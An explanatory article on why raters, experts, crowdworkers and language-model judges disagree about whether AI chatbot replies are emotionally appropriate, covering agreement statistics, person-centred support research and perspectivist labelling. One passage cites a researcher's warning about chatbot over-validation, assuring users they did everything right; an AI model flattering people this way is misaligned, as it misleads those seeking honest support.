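# Disagreement between raters and between cultures over whether AI replies are emotionally appropriate

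## What raters are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

Emotional appropriateness is how well a reply fits the feelings and situation of the person it answers. Many people now take their troubles to AI chat systems, which run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Developers and researchers want to know whether the replies are good, and they mostly find out by having them scored. The scorer may be a lay rater (a paid or volunteer scorer without clinical or communication training), a clinician, or another language model. These judges often disagree about the same reply, and people from different cultures may want different kinds of comfort. There are two main views of the disagreement. One is that a standard for good supportive replies exists and raters need training to apply it. The other is that competent people hold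 different standards, which training cannot merge without losing something.

Raters can easily disagree over whether a chatbot's reply is emotionally appropriate. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot from her office: "I missed Mum's birthday dinner for a work deadline and my sister told the whole family I'm selfish. She always does this. I've been crying in the toilets and I've got a meeting in an hour."

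A feeling-first reply might run: "I'm so sorry. That sounds really painful, and it makes sense that you're in tears. I wonder if part of you feels guilty about missing the dinner, too. What was it like when you heard what she'd said?" A rater would have good reason to call this empathic, since it acknowledges her distress and treats it as reasonable. But a reply is intrusive when it goes further than the person wants, for example by giving unsolicited advice, probing, or naming feelings the person never expressed. This reply raises guilt, which she never mentioned, and its closing question invites her to open up just before she has to face her colleagues. A rater could even call it dismissive, because it offers nothing to help her with the meeting.

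An advice-first reply might read, "Ring your mum tonight and apologise for missing the dinner, before this gets any bigger. Then message your sister privately and ask her to bring complaints to you. If this is a pattern, a counsellor could help you set boundaries." She asked for none of this, so many raters would call it intrusive. They could also call it dismissive, meaning that it ignores, minimises or hurries past what the person feels. It doesn't mention her tears, and telling her to apologise may sound like taking her sister's side. But some people see concrete help as the sincerest form of care, and to them a reply that tries to mend things with her mother is the empathic one.

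The last reply is brief and practical: "That's rough. Splash some cold water on your face, then write down the first two things you need to say in the meeting. The family stuff will keep until tonight." The final sentence gives the quarrel little attention and sets her priorities for her, which a rater might find pushy. But of the three replies, only this one takes account of how little time she has. Someone who wanted to get through the next hour could well feel better understood by it than by four sentences about pain and guilt.

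None of these readings is unreasonable. The woman, as the recipient, could say which reply she wanted, but recipients rarely do the scoring. Most scores come from onlookers, who judge replies written to somebody else.

### What the scores are for

Developers use such ratings to train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score replies or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and adjust the chat model so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. If raters tend to prefer replies that address feelings first, the finished system will tend to give such replies to everyone, including people who would have preferred a different kind.

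Researchers also use ratings in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of messages for comparing systems with one another or with people. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support and asked raters how empathic the replies were. Replies by human writers with a psychology background averaged 3.71, while those by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Ratings of appropriateness showed the same pattern. Such comparisons depend on who the raters are and what they take "empathic" to mean.

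Developers can also check a new version of a system before release by running it on a stock of test messages and looking for replies that seem cold or pushy. Human scoring is slow and expensive at that volume, so a language model may do it instead, but someone first has to compare the model's scores with human ones. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three experts, three language models and a larger group of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) answered the same questions about 200 text conversations in which one person shares a trouble and another tries to help. Researchers usually grade a model in this setting by treating the experts' median score as correct and counting how often the model matches it. Kumar and colleagues report that count too, although they think it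 hides a lot of information.

All of these uses are easier with one score per reply, so researchers usually combine the raters' scores into a gold label, which everyone who later uses the data treats as correct. The gold label is commonly a mean, a median, a majority vote or a score the raters agree on through discussion.

The rule for turning raters' scores into labels can hide large differences between those scores. In *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, Xu and Jiang (2024) used 1,833 customer-service chats between humans. Two raters read one sampled utterance from each chat and scored it from 1 to 5 on four aspects of perceived empathy: engagement, understanding, sympathy and helpfulness. An aspect was labelled "true" only if both raters scored it above 4, meaning both gave it a 5. An utterance with a 5 and a 4 therefore got the same label as one with two 1s.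 Xu and Jiang then trained classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on these labels and tested them against labels produced by the same rule. A high accuracy score therefore shows only that a classifier reproduces the rule's labels.

Averaging also hides disagreement. If five raters give the advice-first reply 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the mean is 3, the same as if all five had given it a 3.

### Presence, strength and fit

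Some disagreement between raters comes from the question researchers ask them. Studies often don't separate whether a behaviour is present in a reply, how strong it is, and whether it is appropriate for the person receiving it.

Presence is the easiest to judge, since raters can point to words on the page. Gueorguieva and colleagues listed ten "tactics", including validation (telling someone that their feelings make sense), paraphrasing, questioning, self-disclosure and advice, and had raters mark the phrases where each one occurs. On that list, the feeling-first reply contains an emotional expression, validation and a question, while the advice-first reply contains little besides advice. Two raters could agree on which tactics each reply contains even if they disagree about which reply is kinder.

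Judging how strongly a reply shows a quality is harder than judging whether it shows it at all. In EPITOME, one of the four scoring frameworks in the study by Kumar and colleagues, raters score a reply's attempt to explore the other person's experiences and feelings as none, weak or strong. One reply asked the person whether there was anyone in their life they could reach out to. The experts and the crowdworker all counted this as exploration. The experts rated it weak because it was superficial and pushed the effort of support back onto the person asking for it, while the crowdworker rated it strong. A single agreement figure for "exploration" will not show that the raters agreed on its presence but disagreed on its strength.

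Emotional appropriateness depends on how well a reply fits the situation, which can't be judged just by listing the phrases it contains. Xu and Jiang asked raters separately whether an utterance contained a given intent, such as apologising, and how empathic it would seem to the customer. Utterances with an apology averaged 3.12 for perceived sympathy, against 3.07 for those without one. The difference was larger for openly expressed sympathy, at 3.48 against 3.04. A supportive-sounding phrase is therefore a fairly weak guide to how a person will take it, and even these scores came from third parties, as Xu and Jiang acknowledge.

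Several questionnaires require raters to judge fit implicitly. In Lend an Ear, another framework in the study by Kumar and colleagues, raters say "to what extent" the supporter gave "unsolicited advice". They are rating an amount, but they have to decide what the other person was asking for before they can call advice unsolicited. In the Empathetic Dialogues framework, raters give a single score for whether replies seemed appropriate and whether they were on topic. All three replies to the woman in the office are on topic. Raters judge fit more directly in the Perceived Empathy framework, where they rate how far a reply would make the person feel understood, accepted or cared for, though this requires them to predict a stranger's reaction.

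Raters can disagree widely about whether a reply fits, as one Lend an Ear conversation shows. The supporter remarked that everyone wishes things were different. One crowdworker marked this as validating the partner's emotions, another as encouraging them to say more, a third as demonstrating understanding and a fourth as dismissing emotions. The experts agreed with the fourth, reasoning that the remark treats a particular person's trouble as something everybody has. Although the wording is clear, the raters disagreed about how it would affect the listener.

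### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of replies to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to compute and interpret, but two raters who both choose one particular score most of the time will often agree even if they ignore the replies.

Suppose raters A and B each mark 100 replies as acceptable or not.

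| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| **A rejects** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 68 + 8 = 76 replies, or 76%. Now suppose that each rater had handed out 80 acceptances and 20 rejections at random. Both would accept a given reply with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would reject it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

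κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. The table shows why kappa is only 0.25 even though the raters agreed on 76% of the replies. Each rater rejected 20 replies, but only 8 of these were the same, compared with the 4 expected if both had rejected replies at random.

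Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. If A and B still agreed on 76 replies but each accepted only half of the replies, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.52. This influence is called prevalence. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists it among the factors that change the size of kappa, along with non-independent ratings and bias between raters.

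In three published comparisons, the highest percentage agreement came with the lowest kappa. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching text, has data on 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who were asked in a questionnaire and again in an interview whether they had ever smoked. The answers matched for 91.5% of the children, and kappa works out at 0.80. Xu and Jiang's two raters agreed 90.23% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.615. In a 2012 guide for health researchers, McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555.

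Kappa is also only an estimate from a sample. McHugh's method gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.51 for the 100 replies above. With so few replies and such lopsided ratings, the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to a fair amount. McHugh also cautions that the chance correction assumes raters guess on every item, independently of each other. Raters of supportive replies presumably judge most replies without guessing. She advises calculating both the percentage and kappa.

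Plain kappa has another drawback for graded scores, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa corrects this by attaching a penalty to each size of gap:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Kumar and colleagues used quadratic weights, which make the penalty the square of the gap between two ratings. A four-point gap therefore carries sixteen times the penalty of a one-point gap.

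### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores researchers often report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, explain the underlying idea of reliability as a ratio:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

For supportive replies, the true variance is how much the replies differ in the quality that raters are scoring. The error variance is the rest of the variance in the scores. "Error" is a statistical term here, and it includes both carelessness and settled differences of taste.

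There are ten forms of the ICC, so a bare "ICC = 0.8" says less than it appears to. One choice is between absolute agreement, where raters must give the same score, and consistency, where a constant gap between them does no harm. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, note that a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of such a gap, which is one reason why a coefficient can be low although two raters put the replies in the same order. The other choice is between the reliability of one rater and that of the average of several. For k raters who all score the same n replies, the absolute-agreement formulas are:

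one rater: ICC = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSC − MSE)]

average of k raters: ICC = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (MSC − MSE)/n]

MSR, MSC and MSE are mean squares from an analysis of variance. MSR reflects the variation between replies, MSC the variation between raters, and MSE the variation left after removing both. The formula for consistency omits the term containing MSC.

The second formula generally gives the larger number, sometimes by a wide margin. In a study of emotional speech recordings in Bangla, *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, the ICC was 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average. Similarly, if the single-rater ICC is 0.40, the average of five raters has an ICC of about 0.77. The higher figure means that a second panel of five similar raters would arrive at similar averages, which is what matters if the gold label is an average of five. The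 individual raters may still disagree. A large panel can produce a very repeatable mean for the advice-first reply even when half of its members love the reply and the other half can't stand it. Koo and Li's rule is to report the average-rater ICC if the average will serve as the measurement, and the single-rater ICC if one person's score will.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form needs two raters who score everything. Crowdworkers seldom work like that. Krippendorff's alpha, named for the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, allows any number of raters, missing scores, and either categories or numerical scales:

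α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses how to count disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, researchers usually use the squared difference. In the kappa example, A and B disagree on 24% of the replies. Their 200 verdicts consist of 160 acceptances and 40 rejections, so two verdicts drawn at random differ about 32% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.24/0.32, or about 0.25, almost the same as kappa.

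### The customary thresholds

Most papers translate the coefficient into a word such as "moderate" or "good". The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), and the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* reproduces it. McHugh considers that scale too generous for health research and recommends at least 0.60. Krippendorff asked for at least 0.80 but would accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

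| Coefficient | Source of the convention | Customary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch | slight up to 0.20; fair up to 0.40; moderate up to 0.60; substantial up to 0.80; almost perfect beyond that |
| Kappa | McHugh | below 0.60 inadequate |
| ICC | Koo and Li | below 0.5 poor; 0.5–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent |
| Alpha | Krippendorff | 0.80 reliable; 0.667–0.80 tentative conclusions only |

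These bands are conventions rather than calculated values, and they conflict. The kappa of 0.25 is "fair" by Landis and Koch's bands but inadequate by McHugh's. Koo and Li say that no standard values exist for an acceptable ICC, and they apply their own bands to the confidence interval, not to the single estimate. They add that a low ICC may simply reflect a lack of variety among the things rated. This is a concern for chatbot replies because Gueorguieva and colleagues found that one sequence of tactics fitted between 83% and 90% of the model-written replies in their first study, and raters who score near-identical replies have little true variance to detect. Papers can also misreport the bands, as the Bangla speech study does when it credits Koo and Li with cut-offs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75.

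McHugh takes a stricter line because she assumes that when two raters differ, only one can be correct, so she treats disagreement as faulty data. That assumption is reasonable for a blood sample. But she also quotes Cohen's remark that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". The reply about ringing Mum looks much more like Cohen's typical case than like a blood sample.

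Kumar and colleagues call the verbal labels for kappa arbitrary and set their own benchmark, the median weighted kappa among their experts, which was 0.58. They describe expert agreement as high, but the same experts' alphas ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.55, so none of the 21 questions would have met Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, another teaching text, sensibly points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used. Two raters with a kappa of 0.25 might agree well enough to pick out replies for a second look, but training a chatbot on either rater's verdicts alone would be rash.

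## The view that trained raters can apply one standard

A kappa of 0.25 doesn't reveal why two raters differ. Perhaps neither of them has learned what to look for. People without medical training would disagree about X-rays, but nobody would conclude from this that a fracture is a matter of opinion. Some researchers think of supportive replies in much the same way, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

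1. Supportive talk has features that a reader can find in the text.
2. Training teaches people to see those features.
3. Most disagreement comes from vague questions and from raters who lack the training.
4. Clearer criteria and trained raters will therefore raise agreement.

Matthew Groh, who worked on the study of 200 conversations by Kumar and colleagues, argues for this view in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026). He describes empathic communication as a skill that takes practice, and thinks that people who haven't learned its patterns "won't be able to truly recognize it in conversations". On this view, raters may disagree now but will agree more as they gain training and as the questions improve.

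### Person-centredness

The best-known candidate for a standard is person-centredness, which is how far a comforting message acknowledges, explores and legitimises the other person's feelings. *Emotional Support* (Zdybel, 2015) describes a coding system for it that J. L. Applegate developed and the communication researcher Brant Burleson later tested and standardised. Burleson asked people what they would say to a best friend who was the only one in the class not invited to a birthday party. The system has three levels, each with three sublevels.

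| Level | Treatment of the friend's feelings | Sublevels, from lowest to highest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Denies them | Condemning the feelings; disputing that they are justified; ignoring them | It's only a party, so why mind? |
| Moderate | Recognises them without discussing them | Distracting the friend; offering sympathy; explaining the event without reference to feelings | Perhaps your invitation went astray. |
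| High | Acknowledges and legitimises them openly | Naming the feelings; explaining them; helping the friend see them in a wider context | It hurts when people leave you out, and I've felt it too. Maybe her parents limited the numbers. |

A coder could apply these levels to the three replies to the woman crying at work. The feeling-first reply is high because it mentions her pain and says her tears make sense. The brief practical reply is moderate because it offers two words of sympathy and then turns to the meeting. The advice-first reply is low because it tells her what to do without mentioning her tears. Defenders can count it as an advantage that the coder doesn't have to guess whether a stranger wants to explore her feelings an hour before a meeting.

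There is decent evidence that the text really contains these features. *The Stuff That Verbal Person-Centered Support Is Made of* (2018) used transcripts of supporters the researchers had trained to give low, moderate or high levels of person-centred comfort. A computer's counts of certain kinds of words, such as pronouns and words about thinking, anxiety and anger, predicted the level. In *Verbal Person Centeredness in Interaction*, MacGeorge, Branch and colleagues (2019) recorded 320 pairs of friends discussing a problem one of them had. One team scored each conversation as a whole, and another coded every small unit of the supporter's talk. Particular kinds of unit predicted the overall score. Because the teams were separate, one coder's general impression can't explain the link.

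Scoring a whole conversation is still different from scoring a single message. In *Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations*, coders rated 223 conversations turn by turn. Even when the listener had trained to be highly person-centred, only 24% of the turns received a high code. Good support apparently includes a lot of ordinary talk, and a rater who sees a single chatbot reply may mark it down for being ordinary.

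A standard should also track what helps people. Researchers have asked since at least *Consistencies in Theoretical and Naive Evaluations of Comforting Messages* (1985) whether untrained people judge comforting messages in line with the formal hierarchy. High and Dillard pooled 23 studies and found that messages that were more person-centred did more good, and that people judged them more effective. The link with people's judgements was stronger than the link with actual effects. It was weaker in studies where participants talked to a confederate working for the researchers. High and Dillard also thought researchers needed to define and test the differences between the nine sublevels more precisely, so the three broad levels are probably safer to rely on.

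Two experiments followed people through a conversation. In *How does the comforting process work?* (2006), 258 people described an upsetting event to a confederate. Person-centred comfort improved their mood directly and also encouraged them to put their feelings into words, which helped them see the event differently. The confederates also varied their nonverbal warmth, which a chatbot can't supply in text. *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time* (2021) is closer to the chatbot case because its 281 participants talked to a computerised supporter. Distress fell from start to finish whether the supporter's messages were high or low in person-centredness, but during the conversation it fell with successive high messages and changed little with successive low ones.

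Trained coders can reach fairly good agreement when they rate supportive conversations. Kumar and colleagues cite a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for person-centredness from *The Influence of Emotional Support Quality on Advice Evaluation and Outcomes* (2017), a study of 228 people who talked with a friend for fifteen minutes. By Krippendorff's own rule, 0.73 is good enough only for tentative conclusions. Narrower codes do better. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* uses messages from counsellors on a suicide-prevention chat line, which researchers had coded for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Alpha was 0.90 or higher for questions and for reflections, where the counsellor mirrors what the person has told them, and 0.82 for the share of replies consistent with the method. These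 are binary alphas, so they aren't directly comparable with figures for a graded scale.

Researchers who study AI support have used the theory of person-centredness. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) draws on it to help explain which comforting messages people find sensitive and effective. The paper also suggests that online communities with different norms may have different ideas of good support.

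### The comparison of experts, crowdworkers and models

Kumar and colleagues tested the one-standard view fairly directly. Their preprint dates from 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study on 11 February 2026, according to Northwestern University. The preprint covers fifty conversations from each of four datasets, each with its own framework of questions.

The Empathetic Dialogues conversations are chats between crowdworkers about events that had made one of them feel an emotion such as sadness or shame. The EPITOME conversations are posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit. For Perceived Empathy, people recorded an account of a complex personal situation and strangers wrote back. In Lend an Ear, participants spent four minutes comforting a language model that played someone with a problem at work. For the first three datasets, the researchers chose conversations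 from the top, middle and bottom of the earlier crowd scores so that the new raters would see a range of quality.

The frameworks contain 21 questions, or sub-components, so each expert and each model gave 21 × 50 = 1,050 ratings. Crowdworkers gave another 2,844. All three experts co-wrote the study. One is a senior professor who has taught the subject in hundreds of workshops, another is a less experienced researcher who trained with that professor, and the third is a senior professor who publishes on social support and advice. They read a brief overview and then answered the same questions as the crowdworkers. They did not do the practice rounds that communication researchers normally use, so their training was in the subject rather than in these particular questions.

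Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The researchers compared the crowd's and the models' scores with the median of the three experts' scores. The crowd's median kappa was 0.33 (the preprint's discussion section gives 0.20, but the results and the item-by-item figures support 0.33). The three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with one another about as well as the experts did, so the researchers used Gemini for the main comparison. Its median kappa against the experts was 0.60.

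| Question | Pairs of experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Advice giving (Lend an Ear) | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
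| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.25 to 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Gemini's scores were compared with the median of three people's scores, which smooths out individual quirks, while each expert's scores were compared with those of just one other person. Gemini's 0.60 against the experts' 0.58 therefore doesn't show that it judges empathy slightly better than an expert. The different comparisons probably also explain how Gemini could reach 0.59 on interpretations when two of the three pairs of experts scored 0.29 or lower.

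Gemini's prompt also included a long guide to supportive conversation, which the researchers based on the literature, and three worked examples with expert scores. The guide's advice is to validate first and solve later, to ask open questions and to seek permission before giving advice. This gives the one-standard view some support, since it suggests that the experts' standard can be written down clearly enough for a machine to apply. But the crowdworkers had no such guide, so the gap between them and Gemini partly reflects the instructions.

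Gemini did badly on replies that dismiss emotions, with a kappa of 0.17. In a supplementary comparison, all three models scored between 0.05 and 0.14 under two styles of prompt. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A developer who read only the median of 0.60 could easily install a model judge that misses the dismissive replies it was meant to catch.

Kumar and colleagues take the experts' reasonable disagreements as evidence against using expert scores as ground truth, and they show how misleading that practice can be. They compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, using the F1 score, a common accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses. F1 was 16.4 out of 100 on the full seven-point scale. When they split the scale into "low" and "high", it averaged 68.4 and ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where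 they made the cut.

### Why experts agreed on some questions and not others

The experts agreed most about features that are easy to spot in the text, such as a question mark, an invitation to say more, or a suggestion to try yoga. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low agreement elsewhere to raters having to guess at the supporter's intentions and the listener's emotional state, neither of which appears in a transcript. They think better definitions should help, and that Empathetic Dialogues did poorly because it reduces empathy to a single question.

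This explanation fits much of the data, but not all of it. The question about demonstrating understanding is specifically about paraphrasing, which is a visible behaviour, yet the experts' median kappa was only 0.43. A rater who finds a paraphrase still has to decide whether it captures what the other person meant, and a sharper definition of "paraphrase" wouldn't settle that. A defender could reply that researchers should split the question in two. They could then expect high agreement on whether there is a paraphrase, but judging whether it shows understanding would be as hard as before.

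Low agreement on validation is a bigger problem for the view, since legitimising feelings is central to person-centredness. In Lend an Ear, the experts' median kappa for validating emotions was 0.39. The lowest value for any pair of experts, 0.11, was for fluency, meaning whether a reply was easy to understand. That criterion is clear, so the low value more likely arose because nearly all the replies were easy to understand, which left little variation to agree on.

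### How much training explains

The crowd's scores support training, but less strongly than they first appear to. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers gave credit for good intentions. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever split in that way. This comparison is somewhat unfair because some conversations had as many as 11 crowdworkers, and a larger group is more likely to include one odd verdict. The crowd's higher scores also lower kappa by themselves, even where the crowd and the experts ranked replies in the same order.

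The EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 ratings, but still fell well short of the experts on explorations, at 0.51. Defenders can fairly reply that an hour is very little training compared with a career. But on emotional reactions, which covers warmth and concern, the same workers reached 0.70 agreement with the median expert, while no pair of experts agreed above 0.56, so lay raters seem able to recognise warmth without much training.

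Experts and crowdworkers differ in more than training. The experts were scoring for their own study, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have put in more effort. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to be trained or not, then compare how closely the raters in each group agree.

The same research group has run a randomised experiment on writing supportive messages. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people each comfort three simulated partners. Some received personal feedback from an AI coach between conversations. By the researchers' measure, 21.6% of those coached improved by more than chance variation would explain, compared with 2.9% of people who had no coaching. A model scored the conversations, but independent human raters in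 a follow-up also tended to find the higher-scoring ones more empathic. So people can learn to write in the recommended style, but the experiment did not test whether they also become more consistent raters.

Some researchers already treat disagreement with a trained standard as error to remove. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used essays about news stories and the writers' own questionnaire scores for empathy. When a language model's score differed too much from the writer's, they replaced the writer's score with the model's in the training data. A smaller model trained on the altered data made better predictions, even though the test data kept the original scores. That is reasonable evidence that some of the original scores were careless. But the questionnaire asked writers about their own feelings,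 and a model's disagreement isn't enough to show that a writer was wrong about them.

### Objections and replies

All 200 conversations contain support written by people, and the researchers chose most of them to include both good and bad support. Chatbot replies tend to be more alike, so raters may agree less about them. Defenders of the view can reply that a feature in the text is there no matter who wrote it. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) applied the same three empathic-listening features to 3,652 replies about verbal harassment, written by lay people, licensed mental-health professionals and four language models. The models' replies scored highest on all three. However, GPT-4o gave those scores, so the result isn't evidence that trained people would agree about AI replies.

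Three experts are also a small panel, and one of them learned from another, so some of their agreement may come from belonging to the same school. Kumar and colleagues call their expert figures a conservative lower bound, because coders normally practise together until they reach a set level of agreement. This is a good reply to the criticism that 0.58 is low, but it gives less support to the claim that the standard is correct, since such practice corrects a coder with a thoughtful objection in the same way as a careless one. The next section discusses psychiatrists who disagreed about AI replies despite long clinical training, which is harder to reconcile with the view.

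The 21 questions also overlap a lot. The researchers measured this with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the answers to one question can be predicted from the answers to the others. A value of 10 means that the other questions account for 90% of the variation in that question's answers. All three Empathetic Dialogues questions exceeded 10, and eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy were high enough for the researchers to question their usefulness. Asking whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen is, in practice, close to asking one question six times. The experts have therefore agreed about far fewer than 21 separate things, although counting those six questions as one would hardly change the median kappa, because all six values are near the middle.

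The most serious objection is that experts who agree that a reply contains advice may still disagree about whether the advice was fitting. In *Testing a Dual-Process Theory of Supportive Communication Outcomes*, 328 people imagined having a mild or moderate problem and judged messages that varied in person-centredness. How much person-centredness mattered to them depended on how much support they felt they had in their lives, both alone and in combination with the severity of the problem. Culture may also matter, as a later section discusses.

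The recipients in the Perceived Empathy dataset had rated the replies themselves, and their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers both rated generously, which would raise their agreement even if they shared no insight. That could well be right, since the recipients mostly used the top three points of the scale and weighted kappa falls when one group rates higher than another. But the experts' low kappa is equally compatible with the experts having missed what the recipients valued.

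Defenders have a better reply, that the standard can include the differences between people. The guide in Gemini's prompt recommends asking whether the person would like ideas or just someone to listen, so one rule can serve people who want opposite things. Asking works best when there is time for another exchange, which the woman with a meeting in an hour may not want. When nobody has asked, the guide's default is to address feelings first. The coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues couldn't test that default, because the researchers had instructed the simulated partners to want to feel heard and understood. In their introduction, they concede that empathic communication often defies "simplistic rubrics", and that wording which validates in one setting can patronise in another.

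Groh himself warns about over-validation, as when a chatbot assures someone that they did everything right. He thinks models still have to learn from human experts when to confront people. Lay raters can miss over-validation, as a later section explains, but the experts' 21 questions would not have caught it either, because none of them covers it.

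## The view that competent raters hold different standards

Some researchers consider it normal for competent raters to disagree about whether a reply was fitting, and think it is a mistake to train the disagreement away. This view is usually called perspectivism. It grew out of labelling data for machine learning, and its early examples are about typhus and kidney failure rather than comforting messages.

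### The argument from labelling data

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against seven "myths" about data labeling. Four are relevant to supportive replies: that every example has one correct label, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, and that experts label better than lay people.

Aroyo and Welty had workers read sentences, mostly from medical texts, and choose the relation between two highlighted terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that named antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence saying that during the Second World War, when antibiotics ran short, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it had shown which sentence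 was unclear.

They turned this idea into a clarity score. For each sentence, they count how many workers chose each option, then divide the largest count by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If 13 workers all choose the same option, clarity is 13/√169 = 1. If five raters call a reply empathic and five call it intrusive, clarity is 5/√50, or about 0.71. Researchers can then give unclear examples less weight in training and testing.

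Detailed guidelines can raise agreement without making the labels better. One set of official labelling rules required workers to treat geographic relations as fixed. In a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos of the nation's capital, they therefore had to mark her as located in the capital, although on one clear reading she had just left it. Aroyo and Welty call this "perfuming the agreement scores". It challenges the hope that clearer criteria will settle disputes over supportive replies. If a rule said that unsolicited advice always lowers the score, raters would agree closely in marking down the reply that tells the woman at work to ring her mum, even if some of them privately thought it the kindest of the three.

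In one comparison, medical experts were no better than the crowd at identifying the relations expressed in sentences, with an overall accuracy of 0.79 against the crowd's 0.81. The experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and where they did agree, the crowd's most popular answer usually matched theirs. They tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express them. This is limited evidence about rating comforting replies, because the task rewarded literal reading and outside knowledge got in the way. A rater of supportive replies may need a clinician's knowledge of what tends to harm people in distress.

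Researchers who accept perspectivism can still reject some answers. Aroyo and Welty class a worker as low quality if the worker keeps disagreeing with the crowd and rarely agrees with any other individual. They first exclude the least clear sentences, so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned difficult ones, and they report that these measures are more than 90% effective at finding poor workers. But the method needs many workers, since in their experiments the spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence. With only three raters, it can be impossible to tell a careless rater from a thoughtful one who disagrees with the others.

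### Keeping the labels and denying a single answer

The previous section compared scoring replies to reading X-rays. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, note that even radiologists disagree. When 13 of them diagnosed 427 images, their agreement was a respectable 0.76 (alpha), yet none matched the majority verdict on more than 89% of cases. The paper also cites a study in which raters disagreed more than half the time when identifying Parkinson's disease, and group discussion did not remove all the disagreement.

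Applied to supportive replies, the perspectivist argument has three premises:

1. Whether a reply fits depends partly on facts that the text leaves out, such as what the person wants, and partly on which outcomes matter most.
2. Competent raters can fill these gaps differently without making a mistake.
3. A gold label hides their differences and presents the majority's view, or a midpoint that nobody chose, as correct.

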